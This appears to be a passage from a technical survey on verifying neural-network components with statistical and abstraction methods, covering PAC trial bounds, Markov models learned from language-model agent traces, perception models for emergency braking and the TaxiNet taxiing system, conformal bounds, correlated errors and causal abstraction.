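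Transformers raise a further difficulty because they have no state vector that they update from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the approach of Weiss and colleagues to them. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that such a method first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the automaton describes the imitation. It instead extracts Moore machines, which are automata with an output for each state, directly from the transformer. It argues that a transformer that recognises an automaton's language must already simulate the automaton's states. Verifying a transformer through an imitation would mean carrying a proof about the automaton over to the imitation and then to the transformer, with a separate guarantee for each step.

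### What a series of successful trials can establish

Random trials can replace the equivalence query if the engineer accepts a weaker claim, as Angluin proposed in 1987. A learned model is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if the learning procedure ensures with confidence at least 1 − δ that the model disagrees with the component on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The same short calculation gives the number of trials needed for disagreements with a model and for plain failures.

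Suppose a component fails on a share p of the inputs, and p is greater than ε. One random trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which is less than (1 − ε)^n. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this probability is below e^(−εn), which is no greater than δ once

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 6.908, so n is 6,908. An engineer who sees 6,908 successes and no failures can state with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The confidence refers to the test procedure, in that fewer than one in 1,000 components with a higher failure rate would pass such a series.

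L* may propose several automata before one passes, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one by luck. The engineer can allow for this by giving the first test half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on. Test number i then needs (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε trials, which is 7,601 for the first automaton and 13,840 for the tenth. If a component fails a trial and its developers retrain it, they also need a fresh series of trials, because the old inputs are not an independent test of a component adjusted to pass them.

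The formula contains neither the number of weights nor the number of pixels. A network with a trillion parameters needs as many trials as one with ten, whereas the cases in an exact analysis may double with every neuron. But the claim is much weaker than a proof about every input in a region, and there are several ways in which it can fail to protect a user:

- *Rare inputs.* A fault that affects one input in 100,000 escapes a series of 6,908 trials with a probability of 93%. To bring the limit down to one in a billion at the same confidence, an engineer would need 6.9 billion trials.
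- *An adversary.* An attacker searches for the inputs that fail, however rare they are. The single green pixel that changed the traffic light in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example might never occur by chance.
- *A shifted distribution.* Suppose a detector fails on 10% of night images and on no others, and only 0.1% of the test images show night. The overall failure rate is 0.01%, and about half of all test series would find no failure. If half of the driving then takes place at night, the failure rate is 5%, fifty times the stated limit.

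The trials must also be independent. At 30 images per second, a camera delivers 6,908 images in under four minutes, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent trials.

### A surrogate with a statistical margin

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to a component's observed inputs and outputs. DeepPAC, which Li, Yang and colleagues presented in 2022, fits a surrogate to an image classifier within a small region around one image. It samples inputs from the region and measures how far the correct class's score exceeds another class's. It then fits a linear function of the inputs, plus a constant, so that every sampled difference lies within the smallest possible margin of the function.

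The guarantee comes from a theorem about optimisation with random constraints. If the number of samples is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

where d counts the fitted quantities including the margin, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a share ε of the region lies outside the margin, measured by the sampling distribution. The remaining check is exact and easy. If the linear function minus the margin stays positive throughout the region for every rival class, the surrogate predicts the correct class everywhere in it.

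For example, the absolute-value network from the discussion of bounds outputs the absolute value of x, for x between −1 and 1. The fit has three unknowns (a slope, a constant and a margin), so ε = δ = 0.001 requires 19,816 samples. The best linear fit is close to the constant 0.5, with a margin close to 0.5, which puts the upper limit near 1. Because random samples almost never include the end points, the limit will normally be slightly too low, perhaps 0.9999, and the network's output exceeds it near x = 1 and x = −1. The zonotope gave an upper limit of exactly 1, which the network's output never exceeds.

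In exchange, DeepPAC needs only the network's outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues applied it to 20 networks, some of them classifiers for the large photographs of ImageNet. But the number of samples required grows with the number of coefficients. If each of an image's 1.8 million colour values had its own coefficient, DeepPAC would need about 3.6 billion samples, so it has to fit fewer coefficients. Like a verifier's bounds, the surrogate describes only one region.

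### Estimated probabilities and their uncertainty

Many components behave partly at random over a series of steps, and a Markov chain is the standard small model of such behaviour. It has a finite set of states and, for each state, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. A probabilistic model checker can calculate, for example, how likely the chain is to reach a failure within 100 steps.

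An engineer estimates the probability of each step by counting. If 20 of 100 observed visits to a state led to a second state, the estimate for that step is 20%. Seshia and colleagues warn that probabilities learned from data are only estimates, so a verifier must not treat the model as perfect. They are discussing models of the environment, but the warning applies equally to models of a component.

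A chain with two states, "working" and "failed", is enough to show the effect. The specification allows at most a 20% probability that the system fails within 100 steps. In 1,000 observed steps from "working", one led to "failed", so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1% per step. Over 100 steps this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so the model checker reports that the specification holds. But one failure in 1,000 steps is also compatible with much higher failure rates. The table shows the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability per step, and what it implies over 100 steps.

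| Observation | Estimate per step | Interval per step | Probability of failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 0.25% to 43% |
| 10 failures in 10,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% | 4.7% to 17% |

With 1,000 steps, some values in the interval satisfy the specification and others violate it, so a checker should report that the data are inconclusive. With 10,000 steps, the estimate is the same, but every value in the interval satisfies the specification. A checker given only the estimate could not distinguish the two cases.

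When a state has several possible successors, their probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all be at the top of their intervals at once. The permitted combinations form a convex set. Other convex sets are possible, such as all combinations under which the observed counts would have been reasonably likely. Seshia and colleagues recommend convex Markov decision processes, which combine such sets with choices that have no assigned probability.

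Puggelli and colleagues proved in 2013 that a verifier can check a broad class of probabilistic properties of these models in polynomial time. The verifier uses the worst permitted probabilities at every step, even if the real probabilities never change. This covers more behaviours than necessary, so within the permitted set the analysis is an over-approximation in the classical sense.

### Markov models of language-model agents

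A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how model checking applies to such a system. A state records the agent's situation, including its memory and earlier tool calls, and a transition is an action. A specification refers to facts such as whether the user has logged in or personal data has leaked. The full text of an agent's memory has too many possible values for each to be its own state, so someone has to decide which situations to treat as the same state.

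*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) uses a form of predicate abstraction, since people choose the statements that define the states. For a household robot, the two statements are that a fork is inside the microwave and that the microwave is on. Their four combinations, plus a state for a finished task, are the states of the chain. From the recorded runs, Wang and Sun estimate that the probability of eventually reaching the dangerous combination is 4% from the start and 34% once the fork is inside.

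The other approaches derive the states from the recorded runs, or traces. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) learn a decision tree of questions, such as whether the agent has written any files, whose answers best predict its next tool call. Each leaf of the tree is a state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, and clusters similar steps.

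*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each action and its result. The learning algorithm Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. As in L*, a state is thus a class of histories with a similar future. The abstraction map itself depends on a trained component, which may label the same step differently on different occasions.

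| Work | Data | Evidence that the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Sun | Simulated household tasks and seven driving scenarios | Predicted the violation in all seven driving scenarios with an alarm threshold of 30% or 50%, and in one with a threshold of 70% |
| Koohestani and colleagues | 1,000 traces of randomised file operations and 1,000 with injected anomalies | Detected both anomalies in length and in the ratio of reading to writing, with many false alarms for the ratio |
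| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | 2,800 synthetic traces in seven sets, half of each held back for testing | Predicted the share of successful runs at every step limit to within 5.3 percentage points |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 machines | Indirect: the best way of using the chains as guidance raised a smaller language model's successes from 3 to 17 of 60 runs |

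The perfect scores in the driving scenarios are weak evidence that the chain can separate dangerous situations from safe ones, because the scenarios were known to lead to violations. Wang and Sun list three situations from the collision scenario in which the car has neither crashed nor arrived, with estimated collision probabilities between 42% and 57%. A 30% threshold raises an alarm in all three, even when the car is almost stationary and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead.

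The error of 5.3 percentage points was measured more carefully, but on synthetic data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* drew its traces from true Markov chains and added noise, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, but not whether a chain describes a real agent well. The paper leaves tests on traces from two established agent benchmarks to future work.

A Markov chain learned from an agent's runs may mispredict its behaviour if the agent remembers earlier events. Suppose an agent that meets an error always retries twice, both retries fail, and it then gives up. Each run contains three errors, two followed by another error and one by giving up. A chain with a single "error" state therefore gives a 1/3 probability of giving up after each error. It correctly predicts an average of three errors per run, but it also predicts that the agent gives up after the first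 error in a third of runs and meets more than three errors in about 30%, when in fact every run has exactly three.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks for such dependence on history by comparing the chain with one whose probabilities depend on the last two states. On 15 sets of synthetic traces with this kind of memory, the check rejected the simple chain every time, while a test based only on how long successful runs took never rejected it. Alergia could avoid the problem in the example by keeping the three errors separate, since different things follow them, but it would need enough runs to detect the difference. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives automata from the standard designs of the programs that control agents rather than from observed behaviour.

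Wang and Sun give a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the learned chain differs from the true probability by at most ε. In their example with ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, one state needs about 1,087 observed transitions. The true probability is defined on a true Markov chain, so the guarantee assumes that such a chain exists. They also assume that transitions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They call this idealised but justify it by the fresh task and surroundings at the start of each run. That makes separate runs independent, but the steps within a run can still depend on what the agent did earlier.

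The works also differ in how they estimate the probability of a step that was never observed. Suppose 1,000 visits to a state with three possible successors never led to the unsafe one. Koohestani and colleagues would set the probability of the unsafe step to 0. Wang and Sun add a small constant to the count of every step that is possible in principle. With a constant of 1, the estimate is 1/1,003, or about 0.1%. The formula for successful trials gives an interval from 0 to 0.69% at 99.9% confidence, which, unlike the two single estimates, shows how uncertain the probability of a rare failure remains after 1,000 visits.

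Small samples also limit the most detailed chains. In one of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' scenarios, every observed path ended in success, but 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 15%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an interval for each probability, and the intervals are wide for rarely visited states. In one chain, the estimated probability of succeeding directly after a retry is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

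### Whether a statistical model is an abstraction

Unlike a classical over-approximation, a model learned from observations may omit behaviour that matters. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge this about TriCEGAR, whose model over-approximates only the behaviour in the logs. If the model satisfies a specification, so do all the logged runs, but an engineer could have established that by checking the logs. TriCEGAR also changes the meaning of "spurious". It treats a counterexample as spurious when the logs contain no example of it, even if the agent could produce it, and this would include a real fault that has not yet occurred.

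An abstraction needs only a stated relation to the system that lets conclusions about the abstraction carry over to the system, and a PAC guarantee is such a relation. Suppose an automaton accepts only words that contain an @ sign and, with 99.9% confidence, disagrees with an email network on at most 0.1% of inputs. If the network accepts a word without an @, the two disagree on that word. So, with the same confidence, the network violates the property proved for the automaton on at most 0.1% of inputs.

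The guarantee weakens further when the model is one part of a larger proof. If a car uses the component 1,000 times on a trip and each use has a failure probability of up to 0.1%, the upper bound on the probability of a failure during the trip is 1, which guarantees nothing. To keep the bound for the whole trip at 0.1%, the engineer would need to show a failure rate of at most one in a million per use, which takes 6.9 million successful trials. A classical proof does not weaken in this way, because a property that holds for every input also holds for 1,000 inputs in a row.

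Classical proofs also rest on assumptions about the world, such as the hardware ranges in the Airbus proofs. Interval and convex Markov models assume that the true probabilities lie in a certain set, and they support this assumption with statistical evidence from the data. Everything the verifier derives from the assumption is as rigorous as any other proof.

This is the strongest argument for calling a statistical model an abstraction, and it holds if the claim states the confidence, the distribution and, for a Markov chain, the assumption about memory. Once the system is in use, however, a failed statistical assumption is harder to detect than a failed assumption about a sensor. Engineers can detect the sensor failure from a single out-of-range reading, but they will notice that a failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 1% only after many failures, unless they monitor the inputs for a change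 in distribution.

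## Modelling a perception component inside its system

A statistical guarantee for a pedestrian detector limits how often the detector errs, but someone must first decide what counts as an error. In the automatic emergency braking example, engineers can start from the requirement that Seshia and colleagues propose for the whole car, which is to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement would stay the same if another kind of detector replaced the network. The engineers then have to work out what the detector must do for the car to meet the requirement, and find a model of the camera and network small enough to check together with the rest of the car.

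### From a minimum distance to a constraint on the detector

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary pedestrian and can reduce its speed by 8 m/s every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. To stop at least 5 m from the pedestrian, it must start braking at least 30 m away. The camera takes ten images per second, one every 2 m, and the pedestrian first appears in the image taken at 39 m. The camera therefore takes five images of the pedestrian before the car must brake, at 39, 37, 35, 33 and 31 m. If the car brakes fully after a single detection, it meets the requirement exactly when the network detects the pedestrian in at least one of the five.

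The constraint changes with speed. At 10 m/s, the car can stop in 6.25 m and takes an image every metre, so it has 28 chances to detect an obstacle in time. Above 23.3 m/s, even a detection in the first image comes too late. If the car also has a radar that reliably detects obstacles within 15 m, it can stop in time without the camera at speeds up to 12.6 m/s. With this radar, the network's answers therefore matter only between 12.6 and 23.3 m/s.

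*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) turns this kind of reasoning into a general procedure for falsification, the search for an execution that violates the specification. The paper's tool searches by running simulations, so it also works when parts of the system are opaque.

1. Replace the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and find the starting conditions from which the car stays safe. From any other starting condition, the car collides however good the network is.
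2. Replace the network with a classifier that is always wrong, and find the safe starting conditions again. From these, the car is safe however bad the network is.
3. Remove the second set from the first. What remains is the *region of uncertainty*, where a wrong answer may cause a collision.
4. Search for images from this region that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system with the real network on those images, and keep the cases that violate the specification.

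The third step derives the constraint that the network must correctly classify images from the region of uncertainty. Its errors on other images are harmless. Seshia and colleagues add that a specification derived for a component need not be exact, since one that is likely to be right is useful for testing.

The procedure relies on the two imaginary classifiers being the best and worst cases. This assumption is reasonable if each correct detection can only make the car brake earlier, but it could fail for a controller with memory. For example, if a controller stops relying on its radar after the camera classifier's output has changed several times, a classifier that alternates between right and wrong could cause a collision that an always-wrong one would not. The region of uncertainty would then be too small.

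### Two braking experiments

In the first experiment, the car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 40 mph, and the specification requires that it never collide. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that range, the system depends on a camera and AlexNet, an image classifier trained on general photographs, to put the brake controller into its warning mode.

Dreossi and colleagues could not search all possible images, so they described a scene by three numbers between 0 and 1: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. A program turned each triple into an image by placing a car on a photograph of a desert road. They ran AlexNet on 1,000 such images, spread evenly over the possible triples, and interpolated between its outputs to get a simple approximation of the network. The approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7%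 of 300 randomly chosen scenes. For a second classifier, Inception-v3, the figure was 17.3%.

The approximation showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars between the two lanes, perhaps because its training photographs rarely showed cars there. Dreossi and colleagues then simulated the braking system on dark images of cars in that position. The falsifier scores each run, and a negative score means a collision.

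| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the vehicle ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left | 12.41 |

The car stopped safely or crashed from the same speed and distance, depending on where the obstacle stood in the picture. Other candidates were harmless. For example, the car stayed safe from 28 mph and 50 m, with a score of 9.93. Inception-v3 also failed on one scene among many correct ones, but the error had no effect because the obstacle was less than 5 m away, where the system uses radar.

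For the second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained their own network to recognise cows in a driving simulator. The network classified 95% of the validation images correctly. They varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of errors and one isolated error. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

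These experiments find faults but don't prove safety, because the sampled scenes leave gaps. A grid of 1,000 samples has ten values per dimension in three dimensions, but only about two per dimension in ten. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that dividing the analysis in the same way could produce proofs if a verifier could analyse the two extreme versions of the system and a refinement method could cover the whole region of uncertainty.

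### Rendered scenes and real images

The three numbers that describe the desert scene form a small semantic feature space. The program that turns a point in this space into an image is a renderer. The renderer also removes the need to define a car in terms of pixels, because it placed the car in the scene and so the correct answer is known in advance.

The analysis concerns f(R(s)), where f is the network, R is the renderer and s is a scene. Even a proof that f(R(s)) is "car" for every scene in a region would cover a photograph x only if x equals R(s) for some s in that region, or lies within a margin around such an image that the proof includes. The desert scene contains no rain, no dirt on the lens and no second vehicle. An engineer can add a quantity for each of these, but every addition makes the space harder to search. A renderer whose images look real to a person may still omit camera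 noise that affects the network. Applying the results to real images therefore requires separate evidence, such as a comparison of the network's errors on matching rendered and real images.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also covers the states between samples. It constructs a mapping from vehicle states to images, and a tool can bound the mapping's output for a whole set of states at once. This connects the methods for bounding a frozen network with established tools that calculate which states a vehicle can reach. The paper proves that the resulting set contains every reachable state. If no state in the set is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for all the images that the mapping describes, but it remains an assumption that those images match the camera's.

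### A set of possible estimates

An engineer can also leave out the images and model the camera and network together as a relation between the true state and the estimated one. Suppose the network in the braking example estimates the distance to the pedestrian, and the car brakes when the estimate is 35 m or less. If no estimate is off by more than 4 m, the image taken at 31 m gives an estimate of at most 35 m, so the car brakes in time. With an error of 5 m, the estimate could be 36 m. The car would then start braking at 29 m and stop only 4 m from the pedestrian. The controller therefore tolerates errors of up to 4 m, and a verifier can replace the camera and network with a model that may return any estimate within 4 m of the true distance.

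Replacing the network with the stated set of estimates gives an over-approximation if the network's estimate always lies in that set, whatever the weather and lighting. A safety proof for the resulting model of the car then also holds for the real car, as in classical abstraction.

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct such sets automatically. They divide the vehicle's states into cells, and for a true value z* in a given cell they allow every estimate z with

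‖z − (Az* + b)‖ ≤ r.

Hsieh and colleagues fit A and b to the network's outputs, so the centre of the set follows any systematic bias. They base the radius r on the safety requirement instead of the data. An optimisation program finds the smallest deviation from the centre that would make the controller break the requirement, and they set r just below it. CBMC, a verifier for C programs, then checks the controller and vehicle code with the set in place of the network. Finally, they test how often the real network's outputs fall inside the set.

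Their first case study is a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings, to stay in its lane. They considered positions up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and headings up to 15° from straight, and divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell they collected at least 300 images, covering three types of road by day and at dawn. The requirement was that a combined measure of the position and heading errors never increases from one step to the next.

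With 160 cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell inside the safe set in several cells, but very few did in a band of other cells, including those around the lane centre. A perfectly centred car has an error of zero, so any wrong estimate makes the error grow, and the permitted radius near the centre is almost zero. The requirement was therefore stricter than necessary for safety, since a small deviation from the centre is harmless. When Hsieh and colleagues tested the same sets on two-lane roads only, more of the outputs fell inside them because the network's outputs varied less. They saw similar patterns in a second case study, of a farm robot that has to stay within 0.228 m of the middle of the gap between two rows of plants.

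The proof covers the controller for every estimate in the set, but the evidence that the network's estimates lie in the set comes only from tests. Hsieh and colleagues warn that if 90% of the test estimates lie in the set, this does not mean the vehicle has a 90% probability of being safe, because images may occur with different frequencies on real roads than in their tests.

### A probability for each error

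A confusion matrix distinguishes frequent errors from very rare ones, which a set of possible outputs does not. This table records, for each true class, how often the network outputs each class, and developers routinely produce one when they evaluate a classifier.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses confusion matrices to model TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet has 24 layers. It takes a 360 × 200-pixel camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped the distances into five classes and the headings into three, then compared TaxiNet's outputs with the true values on 11,108 images. The outputs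 fell in the right class for 62% of the distances and 70% of the headings.

| True heading | Images | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Each row of the confusion matrix gives the probabilities for one state of a Markov chain. The chain also includes a simple controller and a coarse model of how the aircraft moves. Its size depends on the number of classes, not the number of weights in the network, and anyone who can run the network on labelled images can build it.

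The published probabilities let us follow the chain by hand for two steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. There is a 26.6% probability that TaxiNet's errors cause the controller to turn it right. The aircraft is then right of the line and heading right. From there, TaxiNet's outputs have a 3.7% probability of causing another right turn, which would exceed the heading limit. The probability that the aircraft breaks the limit in this way within two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. This figure applies to the coarse model, in which two turns are enough to break the limit, and is not an estimate for a real aircraft.

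PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates such probabilities for 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues also wanted confidence intervals that reflect the limited number of images. The tool they used for these could not go beyond four steps within two hours, and even then they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data.

They also added a check that runs while the aircraft is moving. It looks for patterns of neuron values that had accompanied large errors on other images. If it finds one, the system takes a new image. About 82% of the images passed, and TaxiNet classified 76% of the headings and 66% of the distances in those images correctly. With the check, the calculated failure probabilities fell.

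*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies the same idea to a car approaching a pavement that may have a pedestrian, another object or nothing on it. The car must stop just before the pavement if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop earlier on the road. For each position and speed of the car and each possible classifier output, the algorithm looks up how the controller would react and adds the probability of that output to the corresponding step of the chain.

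The specification penalises false alarms as well as missed pedestrians, unlike a minimum-distance requirement alone, which a car can satisfy by never moving. Badithela and colleagues note that engineers typically tune safety-critical detectors to miss as little as possible, but argue that this is not always the best way to satisfy the full specification.

### Conformal bounds that depend on the state

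Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, produces sets like those of Hsieh and colleagues but bases their size on the network's measured errors. Suppose an engineer has 999 images with known distances that were not used in training. The engineer calculates the network's error on each image, sorts the errors by size and takes the 990th smallest as the bound. If a new image comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% probability of being within the bound. The engineer doesn't need to know the network's weights or have a formula for how the errors are distributed.

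The 99% is an average over all states, so the bound may hold less often in the states that matter. If 95% of the images show pedestrians closer than 30 m, the bound could hold for all of those and for only 80% of the others, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. But the car in the example has to decide while the pedestrian is between 39 and 31 m away. The engineer can instead group the images by true distance and calculate a separate bound for each group. Each group needs at least 99 images for a 99% bound.

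The verifier can choose the right group because its model of the car contains the true state. The car couldn't do this while driving, because the true distance is then unknown. If the bound for images taken at about 31 m is no more than 4 m, the car brakes in time with a probability of at least 99%. Like other statistical guarantees, this one no longer holds if the images change. It is also an average over possible sets of calibration images, so the bound from an unlucky set can hold less than 99% of the time.

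### Errors that share a cause

Suppose the pedestrian detector succeeds in 90% of images and the car gets five useful images of a pedestrian. If the errors are independent, the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But low sun or a dark coat may affect all five images. If such a cause explains every miss, the detector finds the pedestrian in either all five images or none, and the probability of missing all five is 0.1, or 10,000 times as high.

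Both detectors have the same confusion matrix, so the matrix cannot show which figure is right. It implies only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.1. Testing more single images would narrow the confidence interval around 90% but not show whether the misses occur together. Interval Markov models have the same limitation if each step still draws its error independently.

Badithela and colleagues calculate the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, although the same object stands on the pavement throughout. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and their chain also draws a new error at every step. The effect is largest in their run-time check. An image fails the check with a probability of 17.9%, and the system gives up after ten failures in a row. If failures are independent, this has a probability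 of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. If a dirty lens causes the failures, the next nine images will fail too, and the probability could be as high as 17.9%. The very low probability of giving up therefore follows largely from the independence assumption, though Păsăreanu and colleagues take it as a sign that the mechanism works well. Underestimating this probability mostly leads to inconvenience, because giving up puts the aircraft into a safe state. The assumption has more serious consequences for the two wrong turns in the earlier calculation. If the condition that causes the second error always causes the first as well, their joint probability is 3.7% instead of 1%.

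Published data suggest that TaxiNet's errors share causes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives parts of separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet gave 964 correct and 92 wrong outputs for bright images, but 499 correct and 648 wrong outputs for dark ones. In 621 of the 648 errors, the output was "on the centre line, heading left", and the controller in the earlier model responds to that output by turning right.

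These counts correspond to accuracies of about 91% and 44%. If half of all journeys are bright and half dark, the average accuracy is 67.5%, and a model that uses only this average gives a 0.4% probability of five wrong outputs in a row. Modelling the two kinds of journey separately gives 2.8%, about seven times as high, and almost all of it comes from the dark journeys. Both calculations treat errors within a journey as independent.

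The 2025 paper therefore analyses each scenario with its own matrix. The method searches for a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that limits the probability of failure in every scenario to a chosen ε and still holds after any scenario that ends without a failure. An automatic solver checks the condition, and if the check fails, the method tries a larger ε. Because the condition must hold after each scenario, bright and dark stretches can come in any order. The method works only for causes that someone has identified and collected images for.

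The other replacements treat successive errors differently.

| Model of camera and network | What happens to errors that share a cause |
|---|---|
| Rendered scenes (Dreossi and colleagues) | The simulation runs the real network, so joint errors appear if the renderer reproduces their cause |
| Bounded mapping to images (Estornell and colleagues) | The proof covers every sequence of images that the mapping allows |
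| Set of estimates (Hsieh and colleagues) | The proof covers every sequence of errors inside the set, and nothing outside it |
| Conformal bound for single images | The probabilities of exceeding the bound add up, so five images at 1% each give at most 5%, with or without a shared cause |

The conformal calculation requires each of the five images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. This is doubtful in a closed loop, because the network's earlier outputs influence where the vehicle goes and therefore which images the camera records next. Grouping by state helps, provided that the distribution of images for a given state doesn't also change.

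The most direct solution is to test whole approaches instead of single images. Each trial is then a complete drive towards a pedestrian, and it fails if the detector misses all five times. By the formula for successful trials, 6,908 approaches without a failure show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, however strongly the images within an approach depend on one another. The approaches must still be independent of each other, so doing all the drives on one sunny afternoon would not be enough. Testing an approach also costs far more than testing a single image, and the result applies only to the controller, speed and conditions tested.

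### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Critics can object that these methods replace an unsolved problem about the network with one about the environment. Hsieh and colleagues similarly say that their own method shifts the task to proving that the set covers the network's outputs, a proof they do not attempt. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes approximating perception as projecting the verification problem from images to a lower-dimensional state space. The lost dimensions include the lighting, the weather and the condition of the lens, each of which can change the errors.

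The objection is right that the model of the environment is now the weakest part of the analysis. For the Airbus programs, this model was a short list of value ranges for hardware inputs, but for a camera it has to describe how the world looks, and no engineer can prove that a list of relevant conditions is complete. An analysis of TaxiNet based only on bright images would have used an accuracy of 91%, although accuracy on the dark images was 44%.

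But the move has practical advantages. It gives engineers a requirement they can write down and a claim about the network they can test, such as "at 31 m in daylight, the distance estimate is off by at most 4 m". A confusion matrix doesn't depend on the controller, so engineers can reuse it with a new controller, as long as it doesn't steer the vehicle into states for which they have no images. The radii of Hsieh and colleagues do depend on the controller, so engineers can't reuse them in this way.

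An explicit assumption can also be compared with data from the place of use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an abstraction of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee for the whole system, and then, as a separate step, validates the guarantee offline for the deployment environment. Its formal description treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution and draws a new condition from it at every time step, so a lasting cause such as low sun would still need to be represented in the model.

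Seshia and colleagues also propose that a system should monitor the assumptions on which its safety depends while it is running. In the braking example, the car could measure the brightness and slow to 12.6 m/s whenever it is too dark for the tested images to apply. The radar is sufficient at that speed, so the safety argument no longer depends on the network. This works for darkness because a sensor can measure it. It would not help with a pedestrian whose coat matches the road unless the engineers had anticipated that case and found a way to detect it.

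## Using an explanation of the network as its model

A person who knows how a network reaches its answers could write the method down in a few lines and give a verifier those lines instead of the weights. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues expected explanations to help in roughly this way. They pointed to explanation-based generalization, an older machine-learning idea in which a learner explains how each prediction follows from the data and background knowledge. They argued that a learner is considerably easier to model if its explanations come in a form compatible with formal verification languages.

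For example, a pedestrian detector might output "pedestrian" together with the reason that an upright figure more than a metre tall is standing on the road. Written as a logical rule, this reason covers every scene that meets its conditions, so a verifier could reason about all those scenes at once. By 2022 the three authors noted a renewed interest in using logic to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. They also saw a use for explanations after a failure. If a car breaks its safety requirement, counterfactual reasoning can help establish whether the network was responsible, for instance by asking whether the car would have stayed safe if the network had answered correctly.

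A verifier can rely on such a reason only if it correctly describes how the network produced its output. The reason given with a detector's output could mention the upright figure when the output depended on the colour of a coat. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to describe what the network's neurons compute as an algorithm that a person can follow. They test the description by changing values inside the network and observing the output.

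### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. It treats both as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the rules for the others unchanged.

An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule that translates the values of those neurons into a value of the variable. It ignores any neurons left over. Let τ translate a complete state of the network N into a state of the algorithm A, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. A is an abstraction of N if

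τ(result of N under i) = result of A under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In other words, intervening in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

Consider an algorithm that adds three digits a, b and c by first computing S = a + b and then S + c. Two networks with two hidden neurons each compute the same total:

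- N₁: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(c), output h₁ + h₂
- N₂: h₁ = ReLU(a + c), h₂ = ReLU(b), output h₁ + h₂

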